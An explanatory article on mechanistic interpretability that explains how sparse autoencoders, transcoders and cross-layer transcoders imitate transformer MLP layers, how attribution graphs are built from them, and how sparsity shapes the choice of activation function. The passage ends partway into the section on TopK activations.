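# Sparse autoencoders and transcoders for interpreting MLP layers, and the limits that sparsity sets on their architecture

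## What does an MLP layer compute, and why are its neurons hard to read?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are wide neural-network layers that researchers train to describe what happens inside a language model. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Each method describes a vector inside the model as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen from many thousands, in the hope that a person can give every direction a meaning. In much of this work, researchers study one component of the model, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, and test how well such a sum can replace it.

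Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, which its layers change step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. An attention layer moves information from one token to another, and the MLP layer after it works on each token separately. If $h$ is the residual stream before the two layers, then

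$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The formulas here leave out bias terms and the rescaling that a transformer applies to the vector before each layer. The vector $x$ is the MLP layer's input, and $y$ is the vector that the layer adds to the stream.

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an explanation that skips them leaves out most of the model. Elhage, Nanda and their colleagues studied attention-only models and named the lack of progress on MLP layers as a major weakness of their work.

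### One neuron at a time

An MLP layer takes $x$ to $y$ in two steps:

$$z^{\ast} = \varphi(E^{\ast\top}x), \qquad y = D^{\ast\top}z^{\ast}.$$

The encoder $E^{\ast}$ turns $x$ into a longer vector, the activation function $\varphi$ acts on each coordinate separately, and the decoder $D^{\ast}$ turns the result $z^{\ast}$ into the output $y$. The notation follows *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025). A star marks the original layer, while $E$, $D$ and $z$ without a star belong to layers trained later to imitate it. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, $x$ and $y$ have 768 coordinates each and $z^{\ast}$ has 3,072. Each coordinate of $z^{\ast}$ is a hidden unit, or neuron.

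The same formula is also a sum over neurons:

$$y = \sum_h \varphi(e_h \cdot x)\, d_h.$$

Here $e_h$ is neuron $h$'s column of $E^{\ast}$, and $d_h$ is its row of $D^{\ast}$. The neuron computes the dot product $e_h \cdot x$, which is large when $x$ points in the direction $e_h$, and adds a multiple of $d_h$ to the output. The multiple depends on the input $x$, but $d_h$ is fixed.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called $e_h$ a key and $d_h$ a value, and tested whether people could say what the keys respond to. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of a neuron's 25 beginnings, and found at least one for every neuron. One neuron in the thirteenth layer,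 for instance, responded to text that ended with a range of times.

However, the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so a single label would rarely be enough, and we learn little from the 25 strongest examples about the far more numerous inputs that activate a neuron weakly. The neurons also act together. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. When Geva and her colleagues translated the vectors into next-word predictions, the layer's top prediction matched none of its neurons' top predictions in at least 68% of cases.

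### Activation functions and exact zeros

Geva's group could count active neurons because their model used the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The original transformer used ReLU too, as *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) recounts. Many later models use smoother functions. With $u = e_h \cdot x$, the three common choices are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(0,u), \quad \mathrm{GELU}(u) = u\,\Phi(u), \quad \mathrm{SiLU}(u) = \frac{u}{1+e^{-u}},$$

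where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $u$. SiLU also goes by the name Swish.

| $u$ | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

ReLU, GELU and SiLU nearly agree on large positive inputs, but only ReLU outputs exactly zero for negative ones. GELU and SiLU are zero only at $u = 0$, which a real input almost never hits. The hidden layer of a GELU MLP is therefore dense, meaning that almost every neuron adds something to the output on every token. Many of these contributions are tiny, and a researcher could count those below some cutoff as inactive, but the choice of cutoff would be the researcher's and not a property of the layer.

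### Gated layers

Many recent models change the first step as well. A gated linear unit, or GLU, multiplies two linear readings of the same input, one of which has first passed through an activation function $\psi$:

$$z^{\ast} = \psi(E_{\mathrm{GLU}}^{\ast\top}x) \odot (E^{\ast\top}x).$$

The sign $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and the decoder step stays as before. Noam Shazeer introduced this form to the transformer's MLP layer in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), naming each variant after its choice of $\psi$. SwiGLU uses SiLU, and GEGLU uses GELU. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the parameter count equal, and the gated layers still did better than the plain ones. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen use SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Google's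 Gemma models use GEGLU, one of the targets in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

A gated unit is harder to describe than a plain neuron because its activation depends on two directions, $e_h$ and the corresponding column $g_h$ of $E^{\ast}_{\mathrm{GLU}}$, and its value can be positive or negative. For example, when a SwiGLU unit has $g_h \cdot x = 2$, its gate equals 1.76, so it adds $5.28\,d_h$ to the output if $e_h \cdot x = 3$ and subtracts the same amount if $e_h \cdot x = -3$. The value of a plain GELU neuron never falls below about −0.17, so it can add a large multiple of $d_h$ but subtract at most about $0.17\,d_h$.

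### Neurons that respond to several things

There was good reason to hope that single neurons would be readable. The function $\varphi$ acts on each coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer separately, so rotating the hidden layer would change the results, and training may therefore tend to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. By contrast, rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from or write to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so none of the stream's coordinates is special.

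In practice, individual neurons often don't correspond to single concepts. Elhage and Nanda's group found it hard even to form hypotheses about most neurons. The exception was a set of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to short phrases with similar meanings. Vision researchers had run into the same problem earlier. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists several studies of image models in which some neurons fired on unrelated things.

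Such neurons are called polysemantic. The definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires that two distinct concepts each activate the neuron strongly and that changing its activation changes the model's behaviour on both. The second condition excludes neurons that are active when a concept appears but don't affect what the model does with it.

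The best-known explanation for why training produces neurons like this is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by having them share dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that this can happen in a very small network, which was trained to compress five concepts of unequal importance into a vector with two coordinates and then recover them through a ReLU. When the concepts were always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When the concepts were rare, it represented more than two, with some interference among them.

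Two dimensions can hold five concepts if only one is present at a time, because a ReLU can remove the interference between them. Each concept has a vector of length 1, and the five vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A concept is stored by adding its vector to a total. To detect a concept, we take the dot product of the total with that concept's vector, subtract 0.31 and apply ReLU. If only concept 1 is present, its own dot product is 1, those of its two neighbours are 0.31, and those of the two far vectors are −0.81. After the subtraction and the ReLU, concept 1 is left at 0.69 and the other four are at 0.

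Suppose that concepts 1 and 3 are present together. Their dot products fall to 0.19, so their outputs are zero after the subtraction. Concept 2, which lies between them and is absent, has an output of 0.31. The scheme therefore works only if concepts rarely appear together. When each concept appears independently in 5% of inputs, two or more appear together in about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% when each appears in half of them.

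The example also shows how studying one coordinate at a time can mislead. If concept 1 lies along the first axis, the first coordinate is 1 when concept 1 is present and 0.31 when concept 2 or concept 5 is present. Someone who collected the inputs that make this coordinate positive would find three unrelated concepts and might conclude that the network represents concepts incoherently, even though each of the five has its own direction.

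Based on results like these, Elhage and Hume's group conjectured that real networks noisily simulate much larger and sparser ones. If so, it might be possible to recover the larger network. A layer with 20,000 or more units could give each concept its own unit, and only a few units would need to be active at once because most concepts are absent from most tokens. This reasoning motivates wide layers with few active units, and the first results seemed to support it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable units from a one-layer transformer.

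The evidence for superposition in large models is still indirect, however. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since another group has shown that they can arise even when there are enough neurons for every concept. They also note that methods that produce sparse descriptions can find interpretable units where there is no superposition, so a successful sparse description does not confirm superposition. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also disputes how hard the original neurons are to read.

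### Four measures

Suppose we train a sparse layer to imitate an MLP layer, and for an input $x$ it outputs $\hat{y}$ where the original outputs $y$. Researchers commonly judge the sparse layer by four measures.

**L0** is the number of nonzero hidden units on a given token, usually averaged over many tokens. When a design fixes this number in advance, it is called $K$. Oldfield and colleagues, for example, compare features in layers with $K = 32$. Their imitation of a GPT-2 layer has 24,576 hidden units, so about one in 770 is active on any token. A low L0 makes an explanation short. Researchers often use sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability, but it does not guarantee that the active units mean anything to a person.

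**Reconstruction error** is the squared distance $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2$, averaged over tokens. Researchers usually divide it by either the variance of $y$ or its mean squared size, and this choice affects comparisons between papers. For example, if the squared size of the average $y$ is three-quarters of the mean squared size of $y$, a layer that always outputs this average has an error of 1 when divided by the variance and 0.25 when divided by the mean squared size.

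**Replacement loss** measures how much worse the whole model predicts text when the sparse layer takes the place of the MLP. It is needed because reconstruction error treats all directions alike, whereas later layers may depend heavily on some directions and ignore others. The usual version is the rise in cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Another version is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions before and after the swap,

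$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{\hat{p}(t)},$$

where $t$ runs over all possible next tokens. The two can disagree. Suppose the original model gives the correct word a probability of 50%, "cat" 40% and "dog" 10%, and after the swap "cat" and "dog" have changed places. Cross-entropy on this token has not moved, but the KL divergence is 0.42 (with natural logarithms). Cross-entropy compares the model with the text, and KL divergence compares it with its former self.

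**The Jacobian** is the matrix of slopes $\partial y_i / \partial x_j$, which says how each coordinate of the output changes when one coordinate of the input changes slightly. For a plain MLP layer it is

$$J(x) = \sum_h \varphi'(e_h \cdot x)\, d_h e_h^{\top},$$

so each neuron contributes its write direction times its read direction, weighted by the slope of the activation function at that input. In the small GPT-2 model this is a 768 by 768 matrix, and it differs from token to token.

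The Jacobian matters because two layers can produce the same outputs on ordinary text but compute them differently. For example, two coordinates of the input, $x_1$ and $x_2$, might be equal on every token of ordinary text. If one layer returns $x_1$ and another returns $x_2$, their outputs on that text are identical, so the reconstruction error and the replacement loss are both zero. But their Jacobians are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If a researcher tests an explanation by raising $x_1$ and leaving $x_2$ alone, only the first layer's output changes. The outputs may also differ without any intervention, on unusual text where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are not equal.

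Oldfield and colleagues call accurate reconstruction only "some evidence" that a sparse layer faithfully emulates the original. Barez and colleagues make a more general point about behavioural tests, that good results on a finite set of inputs do not establish which mechanism produced them. Comparing Jacobians is a stricter test, but it can also fail to distinguish between mechanisms. For example, a single linear unit that returns $u$ and a pair of ReLU units that returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$ have the same output everywhere and the same slope everywhere except at zero. Their hidden units are different, though, so a description of one would be wrong about the other.

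## How do sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe an MLP layer?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a transcoder have the same architecture: an encoder, an activation function and a decoder. They differ in what the encoder receives. An SAE for the MLP's output takes $y$ and rebuilds it, while a transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts $y$:

$$\text{SAE:}\quad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E^{\top}y + b), \qquad \hat{y} = D^{\top}z + c$$

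$$\text{Transcoder:}\quad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E^{\top}x + b), \qquad \hat{y} = D^{\top}z + c$$

As in the original MLP, the output is a sum of decoder vectors $d_h$ weighted by activations $z_h$, but here a fixed vector $c$ is added. The biases in $b$ help keep features off. For example, if $b_h = -2$, feature $h$ stays at zero unless the dot product of its encoder vector $e_h$ with the input exceeds 2.

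Both layers can also use the same loss. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_h z_h.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. Because ReLU makes every $z_h$ zero or positive, the sum in the penalty equals the L1 norm of $z$, the total of its absolute values. Researchers want to keep L0 low, but L0 counts nonzero activations, and that count doesn't change when a nonzero activation moves slightly, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. They use the L1 norm instead because it does have a slope. A feature active at strength 2 adds $2\lambda$ to the penalty, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $2\lambda$.

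### Training

The language model itself stays unchanged while the sparse layer learns. The procedure for a transcoder is:

1. Run the language model on ordinary text and record $x$ and $y$ at the chosen MLP layer for every token.
2. Start with random values in $E$ and $D$, and with many more features than $x$ has coordinates.
3. Feed in a batch of recorded inputs, compute $z$ and $\hat{y}$, and calculate the loss.
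4. Adjust $E$, $D$ and the biases slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat with the next batch.
5. Train several copies with different values of $\lambda$, then compare their L0 and their replacement loss.

An SAE requires only $y$. Dunefsky and colleagues used 60 million tokens of web text and gave each sparse layer 32 times as many features as the model's vectors have coordinates. Each run took 30 minutes to 3.5 hours on a single GPU, depending on the model.

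### What an SAE leaves out

Researchers can attach an SAE at several points around an MLP layer, and the choice determines which vector it explains.

| Sparse layer | Encoder's input | Vector it tries to match |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the hidden activations | $z^{\ast}$ | $z^{\ast}$ |
| SAE on the output | $y$ | $y$ |
| Transcoder | $x$ | $y$ |

Bricken et al. trained their SAE on the MLP's hidden activations $z^{\ast}$ in a one-layer transformer, so each feature's decoder vector is a pattern across the MLP's neurons. Since the MLP's decoder is linear, we can multiply this pattern by $D^{\ast\top}$ to find what the feature adds to the output. An SAE trained on the MLP's output doesn't need this step, because its decoder vectors are already directions in the residual stream.

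Neither SAE shows how the layer got from $x$ to its output, because the encoder starts from a vector that exists only after the neurons have been active. Take an SAE on the output. Apart from its bias, feature $h$ depends on

$$e_h \cdot y = \sum_j \varphi(e^{\ast}_j \cdot x)\,(e_h \cdot d^{\ast}_j),$$

where $j$ runs over all the original neurons. In the smallest GPT-2 this sum has 3,072 terms, each with its own nonlinear function of $x$. To explain why the feature is active, we would have to explain the neurons that the SAE was meant to replace. An SAE on the hidden activations has the same problem, since its features also tend to combine a large number of neurons.

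We could instead train one SAE before the MLP layer and another after it, and measure how features in the first affect features in the second. The usual methods either change a feature on one input and observe the result, or use the slope of the layer at that input. But the slope differs between inputs. For a feature that acts through a single GELU neuron, the slope is 1.09 when the neuron's dot product with the input is 2, and −0.08 when it is −1. The same feature can therefore raise the neuron's output on one token and slightly lower it on another.

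Dunefsky and colleagues give an example with surnames. Suppose that on one input, a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP causes some feature after the MLP to activate. From this one input, we can't tell whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the second feature sometimes stays off when a Polish surname appears. Averaging over many inputs gives a general tendency but loses what happened on any particular one.

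### A fixed weight and a changing activation

With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the influence of an earlier feature on a later one splits into two factors. Let feature $i$ belong to one layer's transcoder and feature $j$ to a later one. Feature $i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream. The stream is a sum, so this vector is still one of its parts when feature $j$ takes the dot product with $e_j$. The direct contribution is

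$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The dot product $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input, while the activation $z_i$ varies from token to token.

Here is a small example with a two-dimensional residual stream. An earlier transcoder has features for Polish surnames, English surnames and computer code, with decoder vectors $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. A later feature has the encoder vector $(1,2)$ and a bias of −1. The fixed weights from the three earlier features are

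$$(1,1)\cdot(1,2) = 3, \qquad (2,0)\cdot(1,2) = 2, \qquad (0,-1)\cdot(1,2) = -2.$$

Ignoring everything else in the stream, we can calculate the later feature's activation on any token:

| Token | Polish | English | Code | Total with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kowalski" in a news story | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| "Burnett" in a news story | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| "Burnett" in computer code | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

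We can answer both questions about surnames from the weights alone. English surnames also raise the later feature's activation, and a code context lowers it, so a strong enough code feature could keep the later feature at zero even on a Polish surname.

In a real model, the split depends on some approximations. The transcoder has to be accurate enough to stand in for the MLP. The rescaling before each layer varies between tokens, but Dunefsky's group treated it as a constant estimated from the data. The group also included influence from earlier tokens through attention layers, but took the attention weights as given.

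Dunefsky's method finds a circuit, meaning a small set of connected parts that produces a behaviour, by working backwards from one active feature. It calculates how much each earlier feature and attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention layer) contributes to that feature, and keeps only the largest contributors. It repeats the calculation for each of those, then merges the resulting paths into one graph. The group also calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate a given feature, by taking the dot product of the feature's encoder vector and the token's starting vector. For one feature in GPT-2's first layer, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

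### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

Other researchers had suggested predicting an MLP's output in this way, but Dunefsky's group was the first to test the idea in detail. They used the smallest GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. All three have plain GELU layers, so the experiments tested whether a sparse ReLU layer can imitate a dense GELU layer, but not whether it can imitate a gated layer.

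The group first compared transcoders with SAEs trained on the MLP's output, replacing one layer in each model and measuring the cross-entropy on 3.2 million tokens. At a given L0, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better in all three models, and the gap appeared to be wider in the larger ones. This is somewhat surprising, since an SAE has the easier task of reconstructing its own input. However, the group tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, so better-tuned SAEs might have matched them.

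Replacement loss is also a lenient test of accuracy. In Dunefsky and colleagues' plots, replacing the layer's output with its average over all tokens raised the loss by only about 0.1 nats or less (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). When averaging a layer's output raises the loss so little, the replacement loss can be small even if $\hat{y}$ has large errors.

To compare interpretability, the researchers took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained at the same layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. This SAE reconstructed the MLP's input instead of its output, so that both encoders worked on the same vectors. The transcoder and SAE had similar L0 values, about 44 and 48, and nearly equal losses. The researchers shuffled the features and judged each one from the text that activated it most, without knowing whether it came from the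 transcoder or the SAE.

| Judgment | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With only 50 features on each side, the difference between 41 and 38 is too small to be meaningful. A clearer difference was that 16 of the SAE's interpretable features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder's.

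#### Guessing a feature's meaning from its circuit

The nine case studies tested whether researchers could use circuits to predict what a feature responds to. The researchers picked random features from the transcoder for GPT-2's ninth layer and tried to work out their meaning without reading any text that activated them. They could look at weights, activations and circuits, but could refer to each text only by its index number. In seven of the studies they also ignored which first-layer features were active, because those often reveal the tokens in the text.

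One study examined what contributed to a single feature's activation. The strongest contributions from the current token came from first-layer features for semicolons, and those from earlier tokens came from features for years, opening brackets and surnames. The researchers guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in academic citations, and the text that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

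They counted five of the nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one success, they predicted that the feature would be largely uninterpretable. In one failure, they guessed that a feature responded to "biology" as a subject of study, but it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics. The other failure involved a feature that depended heavily on nearby context, with contributions from many attention heads.

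The case studies also show what the transcoders missed. One feature had an activation of 19.97 on "caught" in "He was caught", but only 0.81 in "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the activations became 16.45 and 9.00, which removed much of the difference between the passive and active uses. On one citation, the semicolon feature fell from 12.48 to 4.86 after the same replacement. A circuit made of transcoder features can therefore identify the right inputs but be wrong about how strongly they matter.

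Dunefsky's group also studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Another team had already traced this ability partly to one MLP layer and examined its neurons. Dunefsky's group kept only the $k$ transcoder features, or the $k$ MLP neurons, whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts, and set the rest to zero. When $k$ was below 24, the transcoder did better than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the probability of all years about equally, sharply reduced the transcoder's performance. The transcoder never matched the original layer, but a few of its features recovered most of the layer's performance, while the MLP needed many more neurons to do so.

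### Cross-layer transcoders

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept often appears again and again. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each in a different layer and each activating the next. They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature still reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP and for every later one. With $\ell$ as the layer number,

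$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(E^{\ell\top}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D^{k\to\ell\,\top} z^{k}.$$

JumpReLU is an activation function that leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. The matrix $D^{k\to\ell}$ holds the vectors that features in layer $k$ contribute to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. The predicted MLP output at layer 3, for example, is a sum over the active features of layers 1, 2 and 3.

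Training covers all the layers at once, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(s\,\lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\right).$$

Here $d_i^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $s$ is a constant. Under a plain L1 penalty, halving a feature's activation and doubling its decoder vector would halve that feature's penalty without changing the output. Multiplying the activation by the length of $d_i^{\ell}$ prevents this. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a feature is strongly active, increasing its activation adds almost nothing to the penalty. This brings the penalty closer to a count of active features.

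Ameisen's group trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%. When the researchers replaced every MLP layer in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. They had chosen prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes the easiest predictions. Replacing every layer is also much harder than replacing one, because each layer then receives the errors of the layers before it.

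The extra decoder vectors make these transcoders take a lot of compute to train. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) spent 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs training one with about a million features for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. For their GPT-2 and Llama transcoders, they report that $\hat{y}$ accounts for roughly 70% to 80% of the variance of the true outputs.

A cross-layer transcoder may also misrepresent the model by skipping repeated steps. If the original model strengthens a concept in seven successive layers, a single feature that writes to all seven hides that process. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model with a known circuit, a cross-layer transcoder could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single-step computations.

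### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how active features led to a model's output on one prompt. Ameisen's group extended Dunefsky's method to build these graphs from cross-layer transcoders, though ordinary transcoders can also be used. They run the original model on the prompt, replace its MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions, and add back the difference between the predicted and true outputs at each layer. They hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values on this prompt. The modified model then has exactly the same activations and output as the original.

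The graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features at each token, the errors that the researchers added back, and the likely next tokens. An edge from feature $i$ to feature $j$ has the value $z_i w_{ij}$. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the sum of the contributions from all direct routes between $i$'s decoder vectors and $j$'s encoder vector, both along the residual stream and through attention heads. These routes are linear once the attention weights and rescaling factors are fixed, so a feature's value before its threshold equals the sum of its incoming edges plus biases.

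Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand and test the graph by changing those features in the original model. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit was wrong but the answer was about the right size, as expected from the two paths.

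Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, applied attribution graphs to Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model continued with "an". In the graph, features for "accountant" led to features that favour "an". Setting such planning features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped smaller models that had wrongly chosen "a".

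These graphs show only active features, so they can miss cases where a feature mattered because it stayed inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for declining to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, we need to know why those features are inactive, but the graph omits them by default. Researchers can look for them by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names.

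The fixed weights $d_i \cdot e_j$ don't depend on any prompt, so they could in principle describe the whole model. But with millions of features sharing one residual stream, nearly every pair has some nonzero weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights into a feature for saying the name of a game came from features with no clear connection to games. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together removed many of these, but it also overlooks features that suppress each other.

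Holding the attention weights fixed causes a different problem. When Ameisen's group asked in which year the Second World War ended and gave three options, the model chose (B), 1945. The graph linked this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the correct year. That step depended on where the model attended, which the method does not explain.

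## Which activation functions can keep hidden units sparse, and what does each cost?

An attribution graph is small enough to read only because most features are exactly zero on a given token and drop out of the sum. The encoder can't produce these zeros by itself. For each feature it computes a pre-activation

$$u_h = e_h \cdot x + b_h$$

A transcoder computes each hidden unit's pre-activation from the MLP's input $x$, and an SAE on the MLP's output computes it from $y$. The pre-activation is almost never exactly zero, so the activation function has to set most pre-activations to zero.

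### Why GELU and SiLU need a threshold

With GELU or SiLU, a sparse layer would be as dense as the original MLP layer, because both functions return small nonzero values for negative inputs. These values also add up. Suppose a layer has 24,576 features, every pre-activation is −3, and the decoder vectors have length 1 and point in random directions. The sum of all the contributions then has a typical length of about 0.6 with GELU and 22 with SiLU, so we could not safely ignore them. Training might push the pre-activations further below zero, where both functions come closer to zero, but we would still need a cutoff to decide which features are active.

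We can build the cutoff into the layer. For example, a function that returns $\mathrm{GELU}(u)$ when $u$ is above 0.5, and zero otherwise, gives exact zeros. Sparsity therefore allows GELU's curve above the threshold, but not its small nonzero values below. The common designs return $u$, or $u$ minus a constant, above the threshold.

Here is what several functions do to the pre-activations (2.0, 1.1, 0.4, −0.3):

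| Activation function | Output | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | (1.95, 0.95, 0.26, −0.11) | 4 |
| ReLU | (2.0, 1.1, 0.4, 0) | 3 |
| ReLU with every bias lowered by 0.5 | (1.5, 0.6, 0, 0) | 2 |
| TopK with $K = 2$ | (2.0, 1.1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | (2.0, 1.1, 0, 0) | 2 |

Suppose the third feature's concept is absent and its 0.4 is only interference from other concepts. ReLU keeps this value. Lowering the biases removes it but also subtracts 0.5 from the two features that should be active. TopK and JumpReLU remove it and leave the other two unchanged.

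### Shrinkage under an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty makes active features too weak. Take a single feature whose decoder vector has length 1, and let $c$ be the activation that would reconstruct the target perfectly. Training minimises

$$(z - c)^2 + \lambda |z|.$$

For positive $z$, the slope of the loss is $2(z - c) + \lambda$, so when $c$ is above $\lambda/2$ the minimum is at $z = c - \lambda/2$. If $c = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the best activation is 1.8. The loss there is $0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76$, compared with 0.80 at the accurate value of 2. If $c$ is between 0 and $\lambda/2$, the minimum is at zero. The penalty therefore shrinks strong features as well as switching weak ones off.

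In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured this shrinkage in trained SAEs. They calculated the rescaling factor that would minimise the squared error of the reconstructions. SAEs with an L1 penalty gave reconstructions that were too small, and the shrinkage grew as $\lambda$ increased.

### Gated SAEs

An encoder has to detect which features are present and also estimate how strong they are. Detection needs a sparsity penalty, but the penalty distorts the estimates. Rajamanoharan and Conmy's group therefore split the two tasks:

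$$z_h = \mathbb{1}[g_h > 0]\;\mathrm{ReLU}(m_h), \qquad g_h = e_h \cdot y + b^g_h, \qquad m_h = r_h\,(e_h \cdot y) + b^m_h.$$

The first factor is 1 when the gate value $g_h$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $m_h$ sets the strength of the activation. The scale $r_h$ is a learned positive number. If $r_h = 1$, $b^g_h = -2$ and $b^m_h = -0.5$, then the feature is off when $e_h \cdot y = 1.9$ and has activation 1.6 when $e_h \cdot y = 2.1$. It behaves like a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1.5 on $m_h$.

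The design is named after the gated linear unit (GLU), which uses two different directions, but here $g_h$ and $m_h$ both use $e_h$. When the group gave them separate directions, the results were slightly worse.

The gate is a step function, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has none. To train it, the researchers used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}(g_h) + \lVert y - \hat{y}_g \rVert^2,$$

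where $\hat{y}_g$ is a second reconstruction that uses $\mathrm{ReLU}(g_h)$ as the activations. ReLU has a slope, so both added terms can train the gate. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which keeps the shrunken gate values from influencing the real decoder. It also makes each training step about 50% more expensive.

The researchers compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs on a one-layer GELU model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, giving the ordinary ones 50% more features to make up for the difference in training compute. At many sites the Gated SAEs needed only half as many active features for the same replacement loss, and they showed almost no shrinkage. Better estimates of feature strength explain only a small part of this gain. When the researchers froze an ordinary SAE's encoder and decoder directions and learned a new scale and offset for each feature, the shrinkage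 disappeared but most of the gap in accuracy remained, which suggests that the Gated SAEs had also learned better directions.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK keeps the $K$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

$$z_h = \begin{cases} \max(u_h, 0) & \text{if } u_h \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

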